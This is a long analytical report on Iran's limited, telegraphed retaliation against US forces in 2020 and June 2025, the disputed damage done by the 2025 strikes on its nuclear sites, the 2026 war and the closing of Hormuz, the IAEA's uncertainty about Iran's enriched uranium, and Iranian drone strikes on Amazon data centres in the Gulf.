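Iran had retaliated against the United States this way before, and that attack came much closer to disaster. On 8 January 2020 it fired between 15 and 22 missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, mainly Ain al-Asad, to avenge the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Shortly beforehand, Iran verbally warned Iraq's prime minister that it would hit only places where American forces were, without naming them, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base* (2020). Iran's foreign minister then tweeted that his country had "concluded" its proportionate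 response, and within minutes Trump tweeted "All is well!"

The Pentagon at first reported no casualties. The count of traumatic brain injuries then rose to 34, to 50 and, by 11 February, to 109, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020). Frantzman, in *New details emerge of Iran's attack on US in Iraq last year*, gives a final figure of 110 and reports that 29 of the injured received the Purple Heart, the medal for American troops wounded in action.

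Ian Williams, a missile analyst, first thought that Iran had tried not to kill anyone, but he changed his mind in CSIS's *Uncomfortable Lessons*, written a month after the attack. Missiles had hit sleeping quarters at about 1:30 a.m. The shelters could withstand small rockets but probably not a direct hit from a ballistic missile, and some soldiers had stayed outside them to guard the base or fly drones. The missiles came in waves, some more than an hour apart, and the base commander thought that Iran had spaced them to catch people leaving the shelters. Iran warned Baghdad about 90 minutes ahead, with no guarantee that Iraq would pass the warning on. Williams credits earlier American intelligence and luck with preventing deaths.

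He may go too far in the other direction, because a state determined to kill Americans would not have warned anybody. Perhaps Iran wanted to inflict real damage and would have accepted some deaths. Either way, both governments treated the exchange as finished, which they could do largely because nobody had died. If a missile had hit a full shelter, the warning and the tweet would probably have made little difference.

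Iran took less risk of killing anyone at Al Udeid than it had at Ain al-Asad in 2020. Al Udeid had air defences, which Ain al-Asad lacked, and the Americans had visibly left. Parry and colleagues interpret the choice of an evacuated base as a sign that Iran wanted to prevent further escalation, but they note that any such attack could still have killed someone.

A state may also keep retaliating after an announced attack. According to Michael Eisenstadt's *Iran’s Retaliation*, published by The Washington Institute, Iran secretly plotted after 2020 to kill Trump and former American officials involved in Soleimani's death. Eisenstadt also warns against assuming that every signalled attack is for show. Tallis thinks Iran may have designed its April 2024 barrage against Israel to fail, but Eisenstadt thinks Iran meant it to succeed. If two specialists can disagree about an attack's intent afterwards,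 a government may well misjudge it while the missiles are still in the air.

### Why Iran treated the two attackers differently

Outsiders have mostly inferred the reasons for Iran's choice from what it did. Analysts point to its depleted missile forces, its weakened allies, its fear of a larger American war and the narrow aim Washington declared. All four factors were real, but some applied to Israel as much as to the United States, and those explain little of why Iran treated the two so differently.

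Iran's missile forces had shrunk. According to estimates collected by ACLED, Iran had 2,500 to 3,000 ballistic missiles at the start of the war. It fired more than 500 and Israel destroyed about 1,000, which would leave between 1,000 and 1,500. Israel also destroyed around 250 launchers, and this probably hurt Iran more, because it couldn't fire missiles without them. CSIS's *How Would Iran Respond to a U.S. Attack?* calculates that Iran fired an average of 45 missiles a day at Israel over the whole war. On the night of 22 to 23 June, it fired six or seven.

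That helps to explain why the attacks on Israel tailed off, but it is much less convincing for Al Udeid. Qatar is only about 190 km from Iran, within range of missiles that cannot reach Israel, and Parry and colleagues thought it unclear whether Israel had reduced Iran's ability to launch those. Scarcity is an even weaker explanation for the warning, because a state that was short of missiles and wanted to do harm would have kept the timing secret.

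Iran's allies gave it little help. Hezbollah fired nothing during the war, the Houthis in Yemen fired two or three missiles and Iraqi militias sent about 40 drones towards Israel, according to the Alma Center. These groups and their Palestinian partners had made between 600 and 1,100 attacks on Israel in each quarter from late 2023 to the end of 2024, but fewer than 20 in the first quarter of 2025. Russia offered only verbal support. Iran's foreign minister was in Moscow asking for more help on the day of the Al Udeid attack, but the partnership treaty between the two countries does not commit them to defend each other.

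Iran fought Israel even though its allies' weakness meant it had to fight alone. That weakness may have mattered more in its response to the United States, because Iran has often used militias to harass American troops without openly taking part. With those groups unable or unwilling to do much, Iran had to either fire its own missiles or make no visible response. This might explain why Iran responded openly, but it doesn't explain why the response was so mild.

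Fear of a larger war fits the evidence better. General Joseph Votel, a former commander of American forces in the region, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Iran knew it was overmatched and did not want another round of American strikes. Eisenstadt argues that avoiding a major conventional war has been the core principle of Iran's security policy since its war with Iraq ended in 1988. After the Taliban killed 11 Iranian diplomats and a journalist in Afghanistan in 1998, for example, Iran massed troops on the border but then armed the Taliban's enemies instead of invading.

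But this principle alone would have predicted restraint towards Israel too. Restraint was more likely to help Iran with the United States. Israel was already bombing Iran every day and would probably have continued even if Iran had held its fire. The United States had bombed for 25 minutes and left. Iran had a great deal to lose if the bombers returned, and it could hope to prevent that by not killing Americans.

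Washington's declared aim made this hope reasonable. A threat of greater force works only if the other side believes it can avoid that force by holding back. Hegseth's statement that the raid was limited to nuclear sites gave Iran that assurance, and the bombers' departure supported it. Iranian officials played down the damage, which Eisenstadt thinks they did to reduce pressure for a stronger response. Israel gave Iran no comparable assurance while it was killing commanders and bombing ministries.

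Iran probably chose its target partly because of its good relations with Qatar. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that Qatar had "taken this punch" as a continuation of its work as a mediator (Prothom Alo, *How Iran's 'telegraphed' strikes on Qatari soil paved way to Israel truce*, 2025). Qatar denies agreeing to the strike, but a hostile neighbour might have been much less willing to pass on a ceasefire offer that same evening.

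Iran's fear of a larger American war and the narrow aim of the American strikes explain most of the difference between its two responses, and Iran's military weakness strengthened the effect of both. Its restraint was therefore conditional. The CSIS forecast, written shortly before the 2026 war, predicted a proportional response to a limited American attack and warned that a larger one could push Iran's leaders to take greater risks. The 2026 attack killed the Supreme Leader, and Iran's response went beyond a single announced salvo.

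### What the strikes destroyed, and what they may have missed

Trump said on the night of the raid that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. Within three days the press had obtained a preliminary report in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) described the report, citing two people familiar with the assessment. Trump and his officials rejected it. More estimates followed, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* collects several of them.

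| Who gave the estimate | Date in 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, preliminary | 23 June | The programme lost a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons went back "by many years" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | Late June | Rebuilding the three sites would take "years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | 29 June | Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months" |
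| Pentagon | 2 July | The programme lost one to two years |

The Pentagon's spokesman said the setback to Iran's nuclear program was "probably closer to two years", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Restarting a few rows of centrifuges is a much smaller job than rebuilding Fordow, and building a deliverable weapon is a separate task. Iran could have been months from enriching uranium but years from replacing what it had lost. Politics also mattered, because American officials were defending a president who had already announced the result, and Israel had just fought a war on the promise of a long delay. The DIA had only a damage assessment made within a day or two of the raid.

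Few people disputed that the physical damage was severe. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, admitted on 26 June that the facilities had been "seriously damaged". Grossi expected very significant damage at Fordow, without having seen inside, because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Outside experts also had to infer the damage from the bombs used and the holes they left, because commercial satellite images do not show the underground halls at Fordow and Natanz.

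Iran's enriched uranium was a bigger problem than its nuclear buildings. Iran had enriched part of its stock to 60%, which takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The DIA thought Iran had moved much of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, possibly to secret sites, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence report says strikes on Iran did not destroy two nuclear* (2025). Iran had time to do so, since Araghchi wrote to Grossi on 13 June that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and the Americans did not bomb until nine days later.

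Some of the material may never have left Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched uranium in tunnels. Satellite pictures from 20 June showed that Iran had filled the tunnel entrances with earth, probably to contain an explosion or stop hazardous material from escaping. The United States then hit some of the entrances with missiles but dropped no penetrating bombs there. The uranium could have been intact behind the rubble or somewhere else. In early July ACLED still described its fate as unknown.

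Iran said on 23 June that it would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after threatening to leave. Iraq had also stayed in the treaty in 1981 while it began a secret weapons programme, so Iran's promise gave Israel little reassurance. Chatham House had warned on the first day of the bombing that it would strengthen the Iranians who wanted a bomb to deter further attacks. They now had a better argument than before the war, and Iran possibly still had enough material for nine weapons. Israel could not be sure where that material was, and the ceasefire did not require Iran to disclose its location.

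## From the June 2025 ceasefire to the war of 2026

The ceasefire of 24 June 2025 held for eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Within hours Iran hit back at Israel, American bases and the Arab states of the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel that tankers use to leave the Gulf. In early December the two sides were still exchanging fire. The 2025 strikes helped cause this war, mainly because they left behind uranium that nobody could inspect. They do not explain why the war began when it did, or why the attackers' aims had grown.

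### Inspectors kept out and sanctions restored

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 because it thought the country was unsafe for them, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran later let inspectors visit unbombed sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor. It kept them out of the bombed sites and sent no updated reports on its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks and write rules for inspecting attacked sites.

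Iran may have been hiding something, but it also had a military reason to refuse. An accurate report on which underground halls had survived would have helped anyone planning a second raid.

Britain, France and Germany responded with "snapback", a procedure from the 2015 nuclear agreement that let any remaining member restore UN sanctions without a veto. Britain told the Security Council that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had documented Iran's serious failure to keep its commitments, according to a United Nations transcript. The Council voted on 19 September 2025, according to Space War's *IAEA says Iran nuclear diplomacy at a 'difficult juncture'* (2025), and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that the Europeans and the United States would "bear full responsibility" for the consequences.

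In the same speech Araghchi said IAEA inspectors were then working in Iran. According to Iran International, a senior Iranian lawmaker had earlier that day called reports of inspections "sheer lies". Iran's government was evidently divided over how much access to allow, or at least over how much to acknowledge. The sanctions strengthened the case for refusing access, because Iran had said it would cooperate with the agency only if there were no hostile acts, including snapback.

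The IAEA's observations from outside were fairly reassuring. In October its director general, Grossi, said that inspectors were not visiting the three sites the Americans had bombed, but that he saw no sign of "any substantive work" there, according to Business Recorder. In an interview carried by Newsday (2025), he said that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium, although there had been renewed movement at its nuclear sites. He also said that Iran was not developing a bomb, according to Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons* (2025).

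The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November. The agency's board still censured Iran that week and told it to account "without delay" for its enriched uranium and the bombed sites, according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that threats and attacks had made ordinary inspections legally and practically impossible.

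The strikes had stopped enrichment, as far as anyone could tell, and no wider war had followed. But they had also ended the inspections that could have confirmed that enrichment had stopped. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Afterwards each government had to rely on its own intelligence, and if one suspected a secret programme, no neutral inspector could contradict it.

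### Protests, a military build-up and talks

The restored sanctions weakened Iran's currency and raised the price of staple foods. In December 2025 the currency collapsed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the collapse the "grand culmination" of a strategy of economic pressure. Large anti-government protests followed, and Iranian security forces killed thousands of people.

The United States then began its largest military build-up in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq and accused Iran of expanding its nuclear and missile programmes. Meanwhile, American and Iranian negotiators continued talks on the nuclear programme through February. Some analysts thought Iran was using its uranium as a bargaining chip and would dilute or export the most enriched part in return for sanctions relief and protection from further attacks.

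In his State of the Union address that month, President Trump said that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. The first claim was hard to reconcile with his insistence that the June raid had "obliterated" the programme. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles.

Prime Minister Netanyahu had been urging Trump to join an attack on Iran's leaders. Trump gave the order on 27 February. According to press reports, Israeli intelligence that Netanyahu supplied was a decisive factor in Trump's decision.

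### The attack of 28 February

Israel sent about 200 fighter jets against some 500 military targets in the largest combat sortie in its history, and said it used more than 1,200 bombs in 24 hours. American ships fired cruise missiles, and B-2, B-1 and B-52 bombers attacked fortified missile bases. Israeli aircraft struck Khamenei's compound while senior officials were meeting there, and killed him, members of his family and several of the officials.

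A missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab that morning. Iranian media put the death toll at 180. In his September address to the UN General Assembly, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, held up a photograph of pupils from a school hit in the American strikes.

Trump said the purpose of the 2026 war was regime change, a goal Washington had denied in June 2025. He cited Iran's support for groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, the killing of protesters, past attacks on Americans and the danger of an Iranian bomb. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its orders were to dismantle the Iranian government's security apparatus. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the attack "pre-emptive", but Iran denied that it had intended to attack the United States, and no public evidence suggests that it was about to. Insofar as the war concerned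 the nuclear programme at all, it was preventive in the narrower sense of the word.

Grossi said on the first day that he had no evidence that nuclear facilities had been hit. The attackers bombed Natanz in the first days of March.

### Iran's response and the closing of Hormuz

Iran launched its first ballistic missiles about two and a half hours after the United States announced the attack. The Israeli military estimated that Iran fired about 170 that day. Iran fired at Israel, at the American bases at Al Udeid in Qatar, Ali Al Salem in Kuwait and Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates, and at the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. It also attacked Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the Kurdish region of Iraq.

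On 1 March a missile got through Israel's defences and killed nine people in Beit Shemesh. In the same few days Iran hit the radars of American THAAD missile defences in Jordan, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and destroyed at least one. Drones struck the American embassies in Kuwait and Riyadh.

Many of the targets had no military purpose. Iranian missiles, drones or falling debris hit Kuwait's international airport, hotels in Dubai and Bahrain, a Saudi oil refinery, Qatar's main gas complex and an Amazon data centre in the Emirates. Satellite images suggested little damage to the gas complex, but Qatar shut it down, which raised fuel prices. On 3 March Iran threatened every economic centre in the Middle East.

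An adviser to a Revolutionary Guards commander said that Iran would set fire to any ship that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and 150 freight ships were soon waiting outside it. This caused the largest supply disruption in the history of the world oil market. The regional war and the oil shock that did not happen in 2025 both began within a week.

More parties also joined the fighting quickly. Hezbollah, which had fired nothing in June 2025, began attacking Israel on 2 March to avenge Khamenei. It also described the attack as a defensive response to more than a year of Israeli strikes on Lebanon. Israel then occupied southern Lebanon. Militias in Iraq attacked American forces.

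Iran may have hoped that damage to the Gulf economies would make their rulers press Washington to stop. At first, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain instead attacked Iran in reply to the strikes on their territory, and the Security Council passed a resolution condemning it. The Saudi crown prince called the Iranian strikes "cowardly" because Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to the American and Israeli attackers.

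The table compares Iran's response in the 2026 war with its response to the American raid of June 2025. Iran's missile campaign against Israel that June was much heavier than its attack on the Americans, but both spared the Gulf economies and the strait.

| | Answer to the United States, June 2025 | Answer to the United States and Israel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | A 25-minute raid on three nuclear sites | Open-ended bombing, the killing of Khamenei and a call for an uprising |
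| Time to first missiles | Less than two days | About two and a half hours |
| American targets | One nearly empty base | Bases in four Gulf states, radars and embassies |
| Other targets | None | Israel, airports, hotels, a refinery and gas plants |
| Shipping | Left alone | Strait of Hormuz closed |
| Iran's allies | Did little | Hezbollah and Iraqi militias joined within days |

### Ceasefires that did not last

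A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Israel carried out huge airstrikes across Lebanon the same day, and Iran resumed its blockade of the strait. After talks in Islamabad failed on 12 and 13 April, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran. It announced an indefinite ceasefire on 21 April but kept the blockade in place.

On 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. By the time negotiators met in Switzerland four days later, Iran had announced that it was closing the Strait of Hormuz again and Trump was threatening new attacks, according to *US-Iran talks go into Day 2 after Trump threats, Hormuz closure* (Pamuk, Graham and Ramadan, 2026). After accusing Iran of attacking a cargo ship, the United States struck the country, and Iran fired at American sites in the Gulf. The two sides agreed to stop on 28 June but still disagreed about who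 had authority over the strait, according to *Hormuz truce holds as US, Iran resume talks* (IANS, 2026).

The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked more commercial ships. By late July Oman and Qatar were trying to broker a compromise, but Iran insisted that ships use a route under its control, and American officials said Trump might attack again (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*). *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (Al-Monitor, 2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts between February and August, each of which brought only a temporary pause. At the end of August Iran agreed to list its conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, after a Qatari envoy pressed it to (Elwelly and Alashray, 2026, *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*).

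Before February, the two governments were arguing about uranium and sanctions. By the summer, the fighting had also created a dispute over who controlled a waterway that ships had used freely throughout the 2025 war, so settling the nuclear question alone would no longer have ended the conflict.

Araghchi and the American envoy Steve Witkoff held indirect talks in New York on 21 September. That month the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive that threatened the Bab al-Mandab strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. In October they fired drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

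Iran and the United States kept exchanging strikes through November, though ABC News reported that the strikes had not returned to the intensity of the war's first weeks. Iran was still attacking ships, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the strait while Iran was launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces. In a preliminary finding, Central Command said another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. In the three days to 6 December, the British agency that tracks attacks on merchant ships recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region and classed five as attacks.

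The war has caused thousands of military and civilian casualties. The Pentagon put its spending at $48.3 billion by November, or roughly $180 million a day. High fuel prices raised inflation around the world, and many commentators partly blamed the war for the Republicans' heavy defeat in the November congressional elections.

### What the IAEA knows about the nuclear sites

Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that since June 2025 the IAEA had not seen "any activity to repair or reconstruct" the facilities damaged in 2025 or 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). An IAEA report in June 2026 had likewise found no activity at key sites in satellite images taken since the war began, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026).

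The finding is useful but limited, because satellite images can show cranes, lorries and new roads at a known site but not centrifuges running in a tunnel or a workshop that Iran has never declared.

The IAEA knows much less about the uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, containing up to 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats about 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out that in its September report the agency could not establish how much remained, in what form or where. The agency also could not confirm that Iran had stopped enriching. The 440.9 kg that news reports often give as the current stock is the estimate for June 2025.

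Grossi has sometimes sounded more confident. In July he said that the agency knew where the material was and how much there was, and that his "general impression" was of it still being at Iran's nuclear sites, according to Xinhua's *国际原子能机构：尚未获准进入伊朗核设施* (2026). He was presumably inferring this from satellite images and old records, while the September report described what inspectors could verify. In March he said that the tunnels at Isfahan held a significant share of the most enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

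Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when Israel began bombing. In November the agency reported that it did not know the plant's "exact location", its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but it has not handed over the design, and the agency cannot check the claim.

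A plant without centrifuges would matter little, but a working one beside the uranium would be more dangerous than Fordow was, because most of the enrichment is already done. Nobody outside Iran can publicly say which description is closer to the truth.

The June memorandum was supposed to reopen the sites to inspectors, and ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026) described inspections as a key part of the deal. But on 24 June Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would discuss access to the bombed sites only as part of a final agreement, and only if Washington actually ended all its sanctions. In August Eslami repeated his demand for wartime inspection rules, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

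The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action in the Council. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Pezeshkian told Fox News two weeks later that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In its November report, the IAEA said it was "critical" to carry out checks in Iran "without further delay" and urged Iran to take "incremental steps" to let inspectors return to the key sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's inspectors were still working at Bushehr.

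### How far the 2025 strikes led to the war

One view is that the 2026 war had its own causes and would have happened whatever Israel and the United States had done in June 2025. Trump's statement on the first day supports this. So does the choice of targets, since an attacker worried mainly about uranium would not need to begin with the Supreme Leader's compound. The killing of protesters gave Trump a public justification he had lacked in 2025. The protests also suggested that the government was weak enough to fall, which helps explain the timing.

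These causes were partly connected to the 2025 strikes, however. The strikes led Iran to shut out inspectors, which made it easier for the Europeans to justify sanctions, and the sanctions weakened the currency before the protests. But the Europeans might well have used snapback anyway, because their complaints went back six years and their right to use it would have expired in October 2025. Iranians also had many reasons to protest besides sanctions. The 2025 strikes probably added to that winter's crisis without creating it.

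A second explanation is that the United States and Israel attacked again to finish eliminating Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon. Trump has said that denying Iran a nuclear weapon was one of the major reasons for the war. The June bombing had left Iran with its uranium and, despite the killing of nuclear scientists, with most of its expertise. Iran had also enriched enough uranium that it might need only a small hidden plant.

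The published evidence does not support Trump's claim that Iran had restarted the programme. Grossi saw no substantive work at the bombed sites in October 2025, and a year later he still could not point to any repairs there. Israel may have had intelligence it has not published. But even without a restart, Israel and the United States had a nuclear motive, because about 440 kg of uranium was unaccounted for and neither country could rule out a secret plant.

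The explanation also fits the diplomacy, because the February talks were about the nuclear programme, and American war aims later returned to nuclear negotiations and the reopening of Hormuz. If the uranium was the main reason for fighting, though, the war has not achieved its purpose, because after nine months of conflict the IAEA is as uncertain about the stock as it was before.

A third possibility is that Iran's restraint towards Washington in June 2025 made a second attack look low-risk. Iran had fired one salvo at Al Udeid air base and stopped, and American leaders could reasonably have expected it to do the same again.

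There is less evidence for this. No American or Israeli official has publicly given it as a reason, though officials seldom admit that they attacked because they expected it to be easy. The preparations suggest that both governments expected a serious response. The United States assembled its largest force in the region in 23 years, and on 27 February its ambassador to Israel told embassy staff who wanted to leave to "do so TODAY". Israel called up 20,000 more reservists.

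Iran's restraint is also hard to separate from its weakness. The failure of its air defences in June 2025 would have made another attack look feasible even if Iran had killed Americans at Al Udeid. Killing Americans might instead have started the larger war eight months earlier.

Iranian officials treat the two attacks as one campaign. According to a United Nations transcript, Iran said the "root cause" of the situation was Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 agreement, Europe's failure to honour it and the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026. Araghchi said on 6 December that every time Iran had negotiated with the Americans, they had "betrayed the process mid-negotiation". He added, "It was the Americans who bombed the negotiating table." He was making a case to an Arab television audience, and he left out Iran's refusal to admit inspectors. But the sequence he describes is accurate. Israel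 attacked two days before a round of talks in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked while talks were under way in February 2026.

The unverified uranium is the clearest link between the two wars. It gave Israel a continuing reason to attack and gave Trump an argument the public already knew. The protests and the hope of regime change better explain why the attack came in February and targeted Khamenei first. Without the June strikes, Iran might still have faced an attack in 2026, but inspectors would probably have known where its uranium was, and negotiators would have had a better basis for a deal.

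### Why Iran's response was so much wider

Between the June 2025 ceasefire and the war of 2026, the change was mainly in Iran's willingness to use its weapons. It already had most of the necessary weapons in June 2025. Its short-range missiles could reach every Gulf state, and its forces could have threatened shipping. It also lost many of its longer-range missiles and launchers that month, so it was probably not much stronger eight months later.

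The most straightforward reason is the threat to the government's survival. In June 2025 Iran could hope to keep American bombers away by holding back. In February 2026 Trump told Iranians to overthrow their rulers after his ally had killed the most senior one. The surviving leaders had little to gain from a mild response, because the only way they had been offered to end the attack was to give up power. The threat of worse to come therefore deterred them much less.

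Khamenei's death may also have removed a source of caution. He was Supreme Leader when Iran gave warning before its missile attacks on American bases in 2020 and 2025. His son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, was wounded in the war. Iran's decentralised strategy let local units fight on without orders from the capital. This helped Iran survive the loss of its commanders, but it probably also made it harder for anyone in Tehran to limit the targets or stop the firing.

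Lessons from 2025 better explain the speed and form of Iran's response. In June 2025 Israel's opening attack killed Iran's top officers before dawn, and Iran's missiles did not arrive until the evening. In 2026 Iran lost its Supreme Leader and still fired at several countries within hours, which suggests it had chosen the targets and delegated the decision to fire beforehand. Iran also had reason to hit the THAAD radars early, because American and Israeli defences had stopped most of its missiles in 2025.

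Iran's leaders may also have drawn a political lesson. The United States attacked them again even though they had shown it restraint in June 2025, so they may have decided that making an attack expensive for everybody had a better chance of preventing the next one. Unlike a strike on an empty base, closing Hormuz raised fuel prices for American voters.

If fear for the government's survival were the whole explanation, Iran should have gone back to limited, announced retaliation once the heaviest bombing stopped. It did fight less intensely after April, as that account predicts. But when the United States carried out limited strikes in late June 2026, Iran fired at several American sites, and it kept attacking ships after signing a memorandum meant to end the war. Iran seems to have decided that using the strait to exert pressure was worth more than a reputation for restraint. This is only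 a rough test of the explanation, because Iran was under threat of attack throughout.

The danger to the government therefore explains most of the difference in scale between Iran's two responses, while the experience of 2025 made the second response faster, better aimed and harder to end. These causes are hard to separate completely, because the attackers expanded their aims in the same operation that showed Iran its earlier restraint had not protected it. An attacker could not safely have predicted Iran's response to the second attack from its response to the first.

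### The four questions for June 2025

1. **Retaliation within weeks:** Yes. Iran fired at Israel for twelve days and made one limited attack on an American base.
2. **Later retaliation:** Iran made no open attack on either country between the ceasefire and 28 February 2026. Its attacks since then have been part of the new war.
3. **Rebuilding:** The IAEA has seen no repairs at the damaged sites. It cannot say whether Iran is enriching elsewhere, where the uranium is or what the undeclared-until-June plant at Isfahan contains.
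4. **A wider war:** Yes, eight and a half months after the first strikes. The main parties were the same, though Iran's allies and several Gulf states joined the fighting this time. The nuclear programme was one of the reasons and regime change was another.

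## Attacks on data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Iran's 2026 attacks on the Gulf economies hit data centres that the region's banks, companies and governments relied on. On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again in April and July, and strikes that Iran blamed on the United States and Israel hit two computing sites in Tehran. These attacks are the best evidence so far of how easily a military can disable large data centres, and weaker evidence of how governments respond, though none was a preventive strike on a rival's AI project.

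### Damage and recovery

AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati sites and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power, according to 404 Media. It did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack. AWS put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. Some accounts that say the drones came before dawn may have confused the time zones.

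The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not disable two of them. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that other data centres can normally take over when one fails, but the drones badly damaged two of the three zones in the Emirates. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counts 25 AWS services interrupted and 34 more impaired.

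People in the Emirates could not reach their bank accounts, pay for taxis or order food. The disruption stayed within the region, unlike some earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world. AWS told customers to move their work elsewhere, but according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), some Gulf governments could not legally do so because their own laws required sensitive public data to stay in the country.

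By late on 3 March, AWS was reporting progress on repairs in the Emirates but expected a "prolonged" recovery. On 15 September, it announced that it could not restore data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said most customers had already resumed operations in other regions from backups or copies (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

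An outage of more than six months is much longer than the first reports suggested. The repairs alone would probably take less time, but Iran attacked Bahrain again, and Amazon had little reason to install new servers in a place still under fire. Customers recovered much faster than the data centres did, but only because they had copies of their data and could rent capacity elsewhere.

### Whether Iran chose the sites

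Iran very probably meant to hit the two Emirati sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran had been hitting its Gulf targets fairly precisely and that its Shahed drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. Stray drones would also be unlikely to hit two separate buildings owned by the same company. The evidence of intent is weaker for Bahrain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* considers it unclear whether the drone there narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else.

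Iranian media reported that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the Fars news agency gave this reason for Bahrain in particular, where the evidence of intent is weakest. The reason is also odd, because bombing a data centre would reveal little about what its servers do.

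When the Guards claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain on 2 April, they called it their first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, according to China Daily (2026). Taken literally, this means the March attacks were not aimed at Amazon as a company. More likely, the Guards were counting only attacks since a warning they had issued shortly before, but the wording shows that their explanations can't be relied on much.

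There is no public evidence that any military was using the three sites. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, and several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But American rules normally require cloud contractors to keep military data inside the United States or on military premises. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the sites were doing military work and could not have been confident of disrupting any.

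Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make an Amazon building a lawful target. According to Just Security, the building itself has to contribute to military action, and an attacker must establish this before attacking. If the sites had no military use and were not about to acquire one, the attacks were unlawful.

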